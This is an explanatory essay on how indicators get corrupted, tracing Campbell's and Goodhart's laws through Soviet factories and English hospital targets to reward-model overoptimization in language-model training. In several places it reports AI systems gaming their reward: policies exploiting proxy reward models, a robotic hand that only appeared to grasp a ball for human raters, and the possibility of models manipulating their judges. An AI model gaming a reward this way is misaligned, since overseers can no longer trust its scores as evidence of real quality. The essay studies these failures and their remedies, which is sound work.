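# Protecting Indicators from Corruption: Remedies from Evaluation Research and Their Counterparts in Machine Learning

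## How an indicator is corrupted, in a factory and in a language model

An indicator is a number used in place of something people care about but can't easily observe. Schools use test scores to indicate learning, police forces use the share of crimes solved to indicate good detective work, and websites use clicks to indicate what readers like. Every indicator is imperfect to begin with. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a model that predicted strokes from medical records, and a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy were among its best predictors. The records showed who had gone to a doctor and been diagnosed with a stroke, so the model had mostly learned to identify people who go to doctors.

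Using an indicator can also corrupt it. Once a number decides pay, promotion or the survival of an office, people find ways to raise it without improving what it is meant to measure, and the number stops reflecting it. Gaming is raising a number in ways its designers would not endorse. Evaluation researchers (who study whether public programs work), economists and scholars of public administration have described the problem and proposed remedies since the 1950s. Machine learning researchers encountered it later. A language model in training learns to produce whatever text earns a high score, even when that text is bad. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, and several of the remedies they have tried closely resemble the older ones.

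### Campbell's law and the nail factory

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the American social psychologist Donald T. Campbell (2011), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a 1976 paper reprinted in a journal in 2011. He proposed two "pessimistic laws", at least for the United States. The more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The two are now known as Campbell's law, and the singular name hides the fact that they are separate claims. The indicator becomes less valid, and the work itself changes for the worse because people do it with the number in mind.

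Campbell's police example, which he took from Skolnick's 1966 study of law enforcement, shows that an indicator can be corrupted with or without changing the process it measures. Departments under pressure to report a high clearance rate (the proportion of crimes solved) could leave a citizen's complaint unrecorded, or hold it back until somebody had solved the crime. This distorted the rate without changing how detectives worked. Departments could also bargain with a burglar caught in the act, who could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed them. These bargains changed the sentences that people served as well as the clearance rate.

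In the best-known case, Soviet planners roughly measured a factory's output by the money value of its products, their total weight, or the number of items. Campbell reports that each measure was a useful summary until it became the official goal. Nail factories with a target by weight then made their largest nails, and those with a target by count made their smallest. Factories with a money-value target settled on a single product, since retooling for another would have interrupted production. This led to a surplus of unneeded goods and a shortage of needed ones.

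Tonnage can become a bad indicator even if the factory reports it accurately. While the factory made an ordinary mix of nails, more weight roughly meant more useful nails. The target pushed the factory toward a mix for which that no longer held. This change bears out both of Campbell's claims, since it damages the factory's work and makes tonnage a poor measure of that work.

The nail example is weak evidence. It appears in parentheses in Campbell's summary of two books on Soviet management, with no factory, year or tonnage, and he called his own cases "predominantly anecdotal". These cases show how corruption can happen but not how often, though Campbell took the danger seriously enough to sketch some remedies.

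The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. According to Thomas and Uminsky, several central banks in the early 1970s set targets for quantities that had moved steadily with inflation, and in most cases the relationship broke down. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the commonly quoted wording, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This covers Campbell's claim about the number but not his claim about the work. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a useful distinction between a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure ever higher is merely useless for the goal, and a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

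### From human raters to a reward model

In machine learning, Strathern's condition that a measure has become a target always holds. As Thomas and Uminsky point out, training a model means adjusting it to improve some measure, so the measure is a target from the start.

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write in reply to a prompt. This probability distribution over outputs is called a policy in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its behavior to earn reward. Finding a reward for something like a good summary is hard. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the solution that became standard, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and applies it to summaries of Reddit posts.

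A rater first reads a post and two summaries of it and picks the better summary. The team at OpenAI collected almost 65,000 such comparisons. The researchers then train a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single score. Training adjusts the scores so that the difference between two summaries' scores predicts the rater's choice. Equal scores mean an even chance, a 1-point lead means about a 73 percent chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring summary, and a 3-point lead means about a 95 percent chance. Finally, the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable and low-scoring ones less. This stage needs no raters, which is an advantage because they are slow and expensive.

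After this training, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) wrote summaries that raters preferred to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times the size that had learned only from human examples, the figure was 43 percent.

Still, the reward model stands in for the raters, and the raters stand in for the researchers, whose judgment was the standard for a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues closely monitored how often raters agreed with researchers. They did so 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 percent). In an earlier, less careful project, raters liked summaries that copied from the source, and the policy learned to write text that the raters liked but the researchers thought was poor.

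Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to optimize against a reward model, and it leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n answers to the same prompt, scores them all with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n increases the optimization pressure. Similarly, a factory manager who cannot alter the machines might ship only the heaviest nails from each batch.

### How far a policy has moved

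To compare gentle with heavy optimization, researchers measure how far the policy has moved from where it began, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of each possible output's new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms, weighting each output by its new probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a model answers only yes or no, with equal probability, and training makes it answer yes nine times in ten. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If training changes nothing, the divergence is zero. It is larger when training favors an output that used to be rare. For example, raising an answer's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 gives a divergence of about 1.6 nats.

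For best-of-n selection, the divergence is roughly log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.19 nats for the best of 2, 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound. The divergence is lower in the yes-or-no model, for example. If the reward model favors yes, the better of two answers is yes three times in four, a divergence of 0.13 nats rather than 0.19, because half the time the two draws are the same answer and selection has no effect.

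### The proxy–gold experiment

The experiment also needs a trusted measure of quality at every point on the optimization scale. Human ratings could provide one, but they would require a great many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the true measure of quality. They had this gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one, and held back a tenth of the pairs for checking. On the rest they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxy measures. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and recorded how the gold score changed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*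 (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies because real human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture in full.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, leveled off, and then fell, the stage that Gao and colleagues named overoptimization. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold score then fitted two short formulas:

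- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how much early optimization helps, and β measures how quickly that benefit shrinks. The researchers fit both to the data separately for each method.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain in the best-of-n formula peaks at 2.5 when d = α/(2β) = 5 and falls back to zero at d = α/β = 10. The gain is in standard deviations of the gold score, because Gao and colleagues scaled that score to have a standard deviation of 1.

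| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers drawn, n | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3.2 | 10 | 60,000 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

The bottom two rows only illustrate the arithmetic. The largest run in the experiment drew 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats, so a curve peaks and starts to fall within that range only if β is more than about a sixth of α. The reinforcement learning formula bends more slowly. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, its gain peaks near d = 4.5 and falls to zero only near d = 12. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails near that point.

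The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they then extended the experiment to n = 60,000. β fell roughly logarithmically as reward models grew larger. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, having started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence from the initial policy. Penalizing this divergence with a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

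These results are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt are less regular. One example in the paper is the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. A single draw produced a rambling answer about mussels. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score (0.90) but a much lower gold score (−0.34). The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole.

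### Why the gold score turns

An imperfect proxy does not necessarily make the gold score fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then choosing high proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to how much each varies. With equal variances, every 2 points of proxy gain bring 1 point of gold gain. Since the gold score never falls in this case, Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must explain the decline. They suggest that optimization leads the policy to produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better among the training examples. The reward model then learns that longer is better, and the policy writes longer and longer answers, well past the length at which this was true. The nail factory is in the same position once it makes only the largest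 nails, because nobody had checked whether tonnage was a good measure of output for such a factory.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach a compatible conclusion mathematically. In their model the measure equals the goal plus an error, and the result depends on how often very large errors occur. When errors follow a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options fades to zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. When large errors are more common than large values of the goal, that correlation can become negative. A measure with an overall correlation of 0.99 may then be safe only for picking out the top 14 percent, whereas best-of-100 selection keeps about the top 1 percent.

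The shape of the gold-score curve therefore depends on the proxy's errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. Such a proxy ranks every answer correctly, so no amount of selection on it does harm. The paper also lists other shapes that theorists have derived, including a gold score that falls from the start and one that falls and then recovers.

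The rise and fall has nonetheless turned up repeatedly since 2022. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar decay at high divergence in methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it where the reward comes from a written list of criteria. In its medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around training step 240 and then declined, while the rewarded score kept rising to 72 percent. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the proxy–gold design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the best attainable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the best attainable gain by only about 40 percent, so collecting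 more preference data helps only slowly.

### What the curve allows, and the limits of a synthetic judge

A measured curve lets researchers compare remedies. Campbell's account of the nail factory includes no trusted record of how useful the nails were, and without one a reformer who replaced tonnage with a count could not have said what the change gained or lost. In the proxy–gold set-up, a researcher can train with and without a remedy and plot both gold scores against KL divergence. A remedy that works raises the peak gold score or delays its decline. A remedy that only slows training leaves the curve unchanged and ends at an earlier point on it, which the researcher could have reached by stopping sooner. The comparison is reliable only within one optimization method. Reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues advise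 against using KL divergence to compare the two.

Because the judge is synthetic, its labels are the truth by definition, so the experiment leaves out the gap between labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Human raters do sometimes reward the wrong thing. In one well-known experiment, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball. The riddle suggests the same gap, since the gold model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48, and few people would prefer the pothole. The gold model and its proxies also share an architecture, so they may share errors, which would make a proxy look more trustworthy than if it were compared with human raters. The policies of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down for models that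 can.

Evidence from human raters is beginning to appear for small amounts of optimization. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used datasets in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories to predict how human-rated quality changes as a proxy gets more weight. Their formula has the same form as the best-of-n curve, with one term proportional to the square root of the KL divergence and another proportional to the divergence itself. It predicted ratings of held-out items better than simpler rules did. But they checked it only up to 0.10 nats, about half the most that best-of-2 sampling can produce, and they say that a negative second term means gains level off and does not predict a collapse.

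## Campbell's 1976 paper and the remedies it set out

Campbell described several cases, including the nail factory, in "Corrupting Effect of Quantitative Indicators", a section of about five pages near the end of a long paper on how to evaluate social programs. The section has one paragraph on remedies. Statisticians and scholars of public administration later compiled much longer lists of remedies.

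### Votes, crimes and bodies

Campbell thought that a statistic used in political decisions resembles a vote, so he began with elections. Chicago took elaborate precautions against voting fraud, while the census had few precautions, and they were easy to evade. Yet people in the region distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census, even though it undercounted young black men, and Campbell thought they were right to trust the census more. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had always worked to corrupt them. Politicians had made little use of the census until recently, and for decades had even neglected the constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each count.

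On this reading, the stakes attached to a number matter more than the precautions taken to protect it. But Campbell bases the comparison on how much people trusted each count and gives no figures for the actual error in either.

Campbell also considered it well documented that the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime figures, because police left crimes unrecorded or downgraded them to less serious categories.

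Early estimates of enemy casualties in the Vietnam War were impossible to verify and too large to believe, so American officials switched to a deliberately conservative figure, the number of enemy bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then began to judge battalions by this "body count", and higher officers passed the pressure down to the field. Campbell blamed this pressure for the My Lai massacre, writing that Lieutenant Calley was getting bodies for the weekly report. This is one of his most anecdotal cases, since he cites no source for Calley's motive.

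### The Texarkana contract

Under a performance contract, a school system hires a company to teach and pays it according to the results. In an experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, contractors gave extra lessons to undereducated children, using teaching machines and individualized instruction. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific items that would appear on the final test. Campbell took the case from a 1971 article by R. E. Stake and does not report how many items they taught or how far scores rose.

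The contractors replied that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that one test. Campbell saw this defense as operationalism, the philosophical doctrine that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. If learning is the test score, the contractors had done what they promised. Most people still thought the affair scandalous. Campbell thought that achievement tests may be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". A test samples a small part of what a pupil should know, and the sample represents the rest only if nobody has drilled the pupil on the sample.

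The defense is a poor one for a teacher, who knows what the test is for. But it accurately describes a policy trained on a reward model, because the training objective contains the score and nothing about what the score was meant to capture. Appealing to the purpose of a measure might shame a contractor, but it therefore has no effect on training.

People were still debating in 1976 whether contractors could fairly tutor pupils on similar items from other tests. Guarding the final test would not prevent two other ways of inflating apparent gains. Campbell had heard rumors of staff giving the first test in a way that kept scores low. Programs could also admit only the lowest scorers, some of whom had just had a bad day and would do better on a second test without any teaching.

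### Campbell's list

Campbell first proposed studying how people had uncovered corruption and building those arrangements into institutions. In Texarkana an outside evaluator found the problem, and in a later performance-contracting study the Seattle Teachers' Union acted as watchdog. The evaluator's strength was its independence, while the union presumably had a stake in finding fault because the contractors were doing its members' work. Two successes are not enough to show how often watchdogs fail, and far more evidence on that question later came from English hospitals.

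Campbell also wanted researchers to study the institutions behind indicators that seemed to resist distortion, and he named the census and the cost-of-living index as examples. The census is an odd choice, because he had just attributed its reliability to politicians not using it. The cost-of-living index is more instructive, since by his own account it was already regularly used in political decisions. He did not identify what protected it, but one plausible answer is that the statisticians who compile it are not the people judged by it.

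The third idea was to use several indicators, all recognized as imperfect. Campbell noted that many commentators, himself included, assumed this would help, although V. F. Ridgway had doubted it in 1956.

Campbell proposed another remedy a few pages earlier, where he discussed why administrators resist evaluation. He urged evaluators to judge policies and never people, whether administrators, students or welfare recipients. He argued that findings about one administrator are of little use elsewhere, whereas any competent administrator with enough money can adopt a policy that works. He thought the rule was morally right, but he also admitted recommending it out of cowardice, because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation and will try to.

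Campbell wanted advocates to justify a new program by the seriousness of the problem, and to promise to try something else if the program failed. Shaver and Staines had objected in 1971 that an administrator with only tentative faith in a program is bound to make a half-hearted attempt at it, and Campbell conceded that the difficulty remained.

### Qualitative knowledge as a check on the meter

Campbell's fullest answer to the Texarkana contractors is in an earlier part of the paper, on qualitative and quantitative methods. He also wrote a separate paper on the subject, *Qualitative Knowing in Action Research*. In the 1976 paper, he argued that science corrects one piece of common sense by trusting nearly all the rest. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a person sees the longer of two lines as the shorter. A ruler can show the mistake, but only to someone who trusts other perceptions, such as that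 the ruler does not stretch on the way from one line to the other. Laboratory meters often malfunction, and scientists usually find out because they have a sense of what the meter ought to show. They could not call a reading wrong if the concept being measured were defined as whatever the meter shows.

Campbell recommended that evaluators systematically collect the judgments of a program's staff, its clients and their families, and observers in the community. He also recommended planning the program's written history from the start, perhaps with professional historians or anthropologists. He considered both these accounts and the numbers fallible, but where they conflicted, he advised evaluators to treat the numbers as suspect until they understood why.

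Campbell opposed replacing measurement with observation. One federal program had hired five anthropologists to spend five years studying the school system of a city of 100,000 people. They arrived after the reforms had begun and had no comparison city, so he doubted that they could tell which of the things they saw were effects of the reforms.

### Ridgway's doubt

Ridgway's article, as summarized by Martin, a professor emeritus at the University of South Florida, describes problems with single, multiple and composite measures. One single measure was a quota of eight cases a month for investigators in a law enforcement agency. Toward the end of the month, they picked quick, easy cases and left urgent but difficult ones waiting. Managers trying to set monthly production records neglected repairs.

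The management writer Peter Drucker recommended in 1954 that firms watch eight areas at once, from market standing to public responsibility. Ridgway objected that such a list leaves each person to guess whether extra effort on one measure gains the organization more than it loses on the others. A composite, which adds the measures up with fixed weights, removes the guesswork and makes people less tempted to ease off on one measure when pressure rises on another. But an Air Force composite was followed by tension, low morale and antagonism between crews.

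Ridgway worried about how people divide their effort among several measures, while Campbell hoped that using several would make corruption harder. Both could be right, and researchers have since tested Campbell's hope with groups of reward models. Ridgway's question about weights also applies to training, where someone must decide how to combine the measures because the learning algorithm needs one number for each output. The Air Force problem, a loss of morale, does not arise with a policy.

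According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, later writers quote Ridgway most for the point that people are likely to read even a purely informational measure as a definition of what matters in their job. This complicates the lesson from Chicago, because a number may distort work before anyone attaches a reward to it.

### Smith's catalog and its conflicts

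The economist Peter Smith turned the collection of cases into a classification. Smith (1995), in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, identified eight side effects, with British examples, and matched them to remedies. Goddard and Smith (2001), in *Performance Measurement in the New NHS*, a guide for managers in Britain's National Health Service, list nine:

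- tunnel vision, the neglect of whatever the indicators leave out
- suboptimization, the pursuit of local targets at the expense of the whole organization
- measure fixation, the "pursuit of success as measured rather than as intended"
- myopia, the neglect of long-term results
- complacency, when an average ranking seems good enough
- misrepresentation, from creative accounting to fraud
- gaming, here in the narrow sense of changing behavior for strategic advantage, such as holding back this year to get an easier target next year
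- misinterpretation of what a number shows
- ossification, when rigid measures discourage new methods

Separating the faults showed that their remedies conflict. Targets for yearly improvement counter complacency, but they reward managers for holding back improvement, and research on the health service found managers doing so. Comparing a hospital with similar hospitals removes that incentive, but somebody then has to decide which hospitals are similar. Goddard and Smith suggest countering myopia with process measures such as screening uptake, since the health benefits of screening take years to appear.

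The economists rated how eleven techniques might affect the nine side effects, relying on their own judgment and not on trial results. They judged that keeping only a small number of indicators would help with one side effect and worsen four, and that measuring patient satisfaction would help with three and worsen three. They expected two techniques to help with all nine: involving staff at every level, and using indicators flexibly to prompt further inquiry, without relying on them alone for control. Smith also advised keeping some uncertainty about which indicator would count, so that managers could not be sure what to game.

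*The NHS Performance Framework* (Goddard, Mannion and Smith, 1998) reviewed the scarce evidence on behavior and pointed out that evaluators often judged a scheme by its own indicators, which is like judging a machine-learning policy by the proxy score it was trained on. New York, for example, published surgical death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were, and the adjusted rates fell. Critics replied that hospitals might have begun recording more risk factors, which would lower the adjusted rate even if the same number of patients died. Rates also fell similarly in Massachusetts, which did not publish such rates.

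Smith's own 1993 study was stronger. It examined how British maternity managers responded to published rates of infant death around the time of birth. He had identified seven possible side effects and found compelling evidence for some of them. For instance, managers concentrated on that rate at the expense of other aspects of care and paid less attention to long-term outcomes.

### The statisticians' protocol

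*Performance indicators* (Bird, Cox and colleagues, 2005) reported the conclusions of a Royal Statistical Society working party on Britain's public services. Its main addition was to treat a monitoring scheme like a scientific study, with a protocol written before it starts. The protocol records the objectives, definitions and planned analysis, along with the perverse behavior that practitioners have warned about and the steps taken to prevent it. For example, one prison indicator counted "proven" assaults between prisoners, so a prison could improve its figure by failing to investigate. Prison staff could have pointed this out in advance.

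They also showed how people can set targets without allowing for chance. Suppose the government wants 75 percent of pupils to reach a literacy standard and applies the same target to a class of 30. For the teacher to be 99 percent sure of meeting it, the class's expected pass rate must be close to 90 percent. Even good teachers will therefore miss the target through bad luck, which gives them a reason to game it.

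Bird and colleagues recommended independent scrutiny and resisted combining indicators into a single figure. They preferred random samples to complete counts where possible, partly as a safeguard against perverse behavior. Sampling is enough to find out whether a policy works, but judging every school or surgeon means monitoring all of them, so Campbell's rule of evaluating policies rather than persons also makes evaluation cheaper. For follow-up inspections, they suggested choosing more institutions at random than from those with unusually good or bad results, and not telling the inspectors how each had been chosen.

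Bird and colleagues had firmer evidence of harm than Campbell did. After New York named individual cardiac surgeons, surgeons tended to avoid high-risk patients, and deaths rose among elderly patients who needed heart surgery. In Texas, rewards for schools and teachers produced rapid gains in test scores, which Bird and colleagues call dubious because schools had taught to the test. These studies are better evidence of the problem than that the remedies work, and the working party asked for research on how to evaluate new schemes.

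In *Hospital league tables*, published in Significance, the working party's chair later recalled that the group had wanted the protocol to be open to everyone. That is hard to reconcile with Smith's advice to keep managers unsure of which indicator counts. Researchers who train models can more easily do both, provided the published protocol stays out of the training data.

### Advice for AI

Thomas and Uminsky brought similar advice to machine learning. They recommend using several metrics without reducing them to one score, combining the metrics with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system affects. To support using several metrics, they cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, and the telecommunications company SoftBank, which measured performance over three time horizons. These examples show what the companies adopted,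 but not whether gaming fell. The case for qualitative accounts is stronger. Automatic essay graders, used in at least 22 American states, gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words, which a human reader would notice at once.

Thomas and Uminsky also summarize four ways a proxy can fail, taken from a 2019 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant. The proxy may differ from the goal, for example through noise. Its relationship to the goal may change at extreme values. The two may move together without one causing the other. Or somebody may manipulate the proxy on purpose. Campbell's cases mostly involve deliberate manipulation, whereas the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues found fit the change at extreme values, which can happen without anyone intending it. A remedy for one failure may do little for another. For example, averaging several noisy tests would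 reduce the noise, but it would not have stopped contractors who knew the items on all of them.

For the same reason, a remedy that depends on what people know, fear or care about may not work on a learned policy. The counterparts in the last column are matched by method, and some of the matches are loose.

| Remedy | Early source | What it assumes about those measured | Machine learning counterpart |
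|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Campbell | They cannot control or mislead the evaluator | A gold measure or human raters separate from training |
| Several imperfect indicators | Campbell; Ridgway doubted it | No single trick raises all the indicators | Several reward models together |
| Uncertainty about which indicator counts | Smith | They would game a known indicator and cannot find out which one counts | Private test sets |
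| Indicators as signposts, not controls | Goddard and Smith | They leave a number alone if it brings no reward | Held-out measures |
| Lower stakes | Implied by Campbell's Chicago comparison | They game more when gaming pays more | KL penalty; stopping training early |
| Process measures | Goddard and Smith | Following good procedure leads to good results | Rewards for each step of the work |
| Accounts from staff and clients | Campbell | They notice what the numbers miss and report it honestly | People reading and rating outputs |
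| Judging policies, not persons | Campbell | They sabotage evaluations that threaten their careers | None close, since training scores individual outputs |
| A protocol that lists expected gaming | Bird and colleagues | They can foresee the tricks and will disclose them | Searching a reward model for exploitable errors before training |
| Staff involvement in choosing indicators | Smith | They support a measure they helped to choose | None for the model, though affected users can take part |

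## English health targets and the remedies Bevan and Hood proposed

Campbell cited two watchdogs that had caught gaming. English hospitals provide far more evidence, because between 2001 and 2005 the government judged them by numbers that the hospitals largely compiled themselves and that nobody checked systematically.

Each year the government published a rating of zero to three stars for every trust, a public body that runs hospitals, ambulances or local health services. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) explains that the rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score, in which a few key targets mattered most. A trust that failed these key targets risked a zero rating, and its chief executive risked losing the job. A trust with three stars received "earned autonomy", which meant less detailed oversight. Gwyn Bevan, a management scientist at the London School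 of Economics (LSE), and Christopher Hood, a scholar of government at Oxford, compared the system to Soviet planning and called it "targets and terror". Bevan had helped to develop the ratings as a director at the health regulator until 2003, so he knew the system from the inside but was not a neutral observer.

### What the reported figures showed

The reported gains were large. In a shorter article for doctors, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared the English figures with those of the other UK countries, which did not adopt star ratings. The table combines figures from both articles.

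| Indicator | England before | England after | Elsewhere in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients who spent over four hours in the department | 23% (2002) | 5.3% (April–June 2004) | No comparison given |
| Ambulance trusts that reached at least 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | 1 of 17 (year to March 2000) | 14 of 17 (year to March 2005) | Wales reached about 50% of such calls, 2001–2004 |
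| Patients who had waited over 12 months for a planned hospital admission | 67,000 (March 1998) | 24 (March 2005) | In March 2003, 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales, 22% in Northern Ireland; almost none in England |

The Welsh ambulance service had the same target as English ambulance trusts, to reach 75 percent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but no star ratings, and its response rate barely changed. The English trusts had had the target since 1996, several years before they received star ratings, and in the year to March 2000 two of them were still below 40 percent. The target therefore seems to have had little effect until managers' jobs depended on it.

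Higher spending is another possible explanation, since the government greatly increased health spending from 2000. But the other UK countries did so too, according to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, an account of Bevan's research by his university. Wales and Northern Ireland also cut their long waits sharply after 2003. Bevan and Hood took this as a sign that England's published results had put pressure on its neighbors, though they also wondered whether gaming explained some of the improvement there.

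England cut its maximum permitted wait for a planned admission from 18 months in 2001 to 6 months at the end of 2005. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared the change in England's waiting times with the change in Scotland's over the same years, so that anything affecting both countries equally would cancel out. They estimated that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days, and the longest waits by much more. Hospitals also treated more planned patients, with no apparent fall in emergency care.

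### How trusts gamed the targets

If ambulance crews record response times honestly, the number of calls at each time should fall gradually, with some noise, as the times get longer. In some trusts the regulator found a spike at eight minutes followed by a sudden drop, which suggests that staff had recorded responses between eight and nine minutes as eight or less. Bevan and Hood report that the regulator found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts. Trusts also differed in what they counted as life-threatening, and the share of calls in that category ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Some trusts allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, which shortened the average response but made rural patients wait longer.

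Some emergency departments kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other patients needed. Another target required a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. In surveys, doctors also reported that some hospitals drafted in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring performance. Across 159 trusts, the average share of patients dealt with within four hours rose from 81 percent before one such monitoring week to 93 percent during it.

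In 2004/05, the official share of patients seen within four hours was 96 percent, but only 77 percent of patients in an independent survey reported a wait that short. Patients may misremember, or start the clock earlier than the hospital does, so the gap of 19 percentage points does not measure fraud. Managers' careers did not depend on the survey, so it resembles the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The survey figure had risen from 69 percent two years earlier, which suggests that part of the official improvement was real.

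The worst documented harm occurred at an eye department in Bristol that met its waiting-time target for new outpatients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff reports of clinical incidents showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and this is probably an undercount. An audit of the recorded waiting times would not have found the problem, because the times were accurate.

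The waiting lists for planned treatment also contained false entries. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of the nine cases were found only after outside pressure. The Audit Commission, which audited health spending, then made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. A later round brought the total to 55 trusts. According to Bevan and Hood, the Commission concluded that the errors were too small to undermine the national trends.

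Propper and colleagues found that English hospitals had also shortened waiting lists without treating patients. The hospitals suspended some patients as supposedly unready for surgery, which stopped the count of their waiting time, and removed others from the list entirely. Neither practice appeared to harm patients' health. The study found no evidence that hospitals had moved patients close to the waiting-time limit ahead of others.

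### The kinds of gaming and the kinds of provider

Bevan and Hood sort gaming into three kinds, all of which Soviet managers had practiced. In a *ratchet effect*, which Goddard and Smith also described, managers hold back this year to get an easier target next year. According to a Soviet saying, a wise director fulfilled 105 percent of the plan but never 125 percent. A *threshold effect* occurs when everyone faces the same target, so a unit that already does better has no reason to keep doing so. *Output distortion* means reaching the target at the expense of something unmeasured, as in the Bristol eye department. Bevan and Hood also apply this term to their evidence of false or altered figures.

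Ratchet and threshold effects are hard to fix together. Basing each target on the unit's past performance removes the threshold effect but worsens the ratchet effect, and a single national target does the reverse. Model training has a close equivalent of the threshold effect, since a model rewarded only for code that passes its tests gets no extra reward for better code. Ratchet effects matter less in training, at least while each output is scored separately and a high score doesn't raise the standard for later outputs.

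The four types of provider differ in their motives:

- *Saints* care so much about public service that they report their own failures. St George's, a London trust, twice drew attention to runs of bad results in its heart and lung transplant program and suspended the work itself.
- *Honest triers* neither volunteer their failures nor hide them. Bevan and Hood put the Bristol Royal Infirmary in this group, because it made no attempt to conceal very high death rates in children's heart surgery.
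- *Reactive gamers* broadly share the government's aims but will game a target when they have reason and opportunity. Many family doctors met a target to see patients within 48 hours by refusing to book appointments any further ahead.
- *Rational maniacs* do not share the aims at all and manipulate data to hide what they do. The example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients.

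A target regime works only if most providers are saints or honest triers and remain so, or if the indicators cover so much of the work that gaming does little damage. Bevan and Hood doubted that either condition held. They feared a version of Gresham's law (bad money drives out good), in which honest managers see gamers rewarded and copy them. The studies they cite put the share of gaming organizations between 7 and 33 percent. Those studies measured different things at different trusts, so they cannot show whether the share was growing, and the claim that star ratings turned honest managers into gamers is plausible but unproven.

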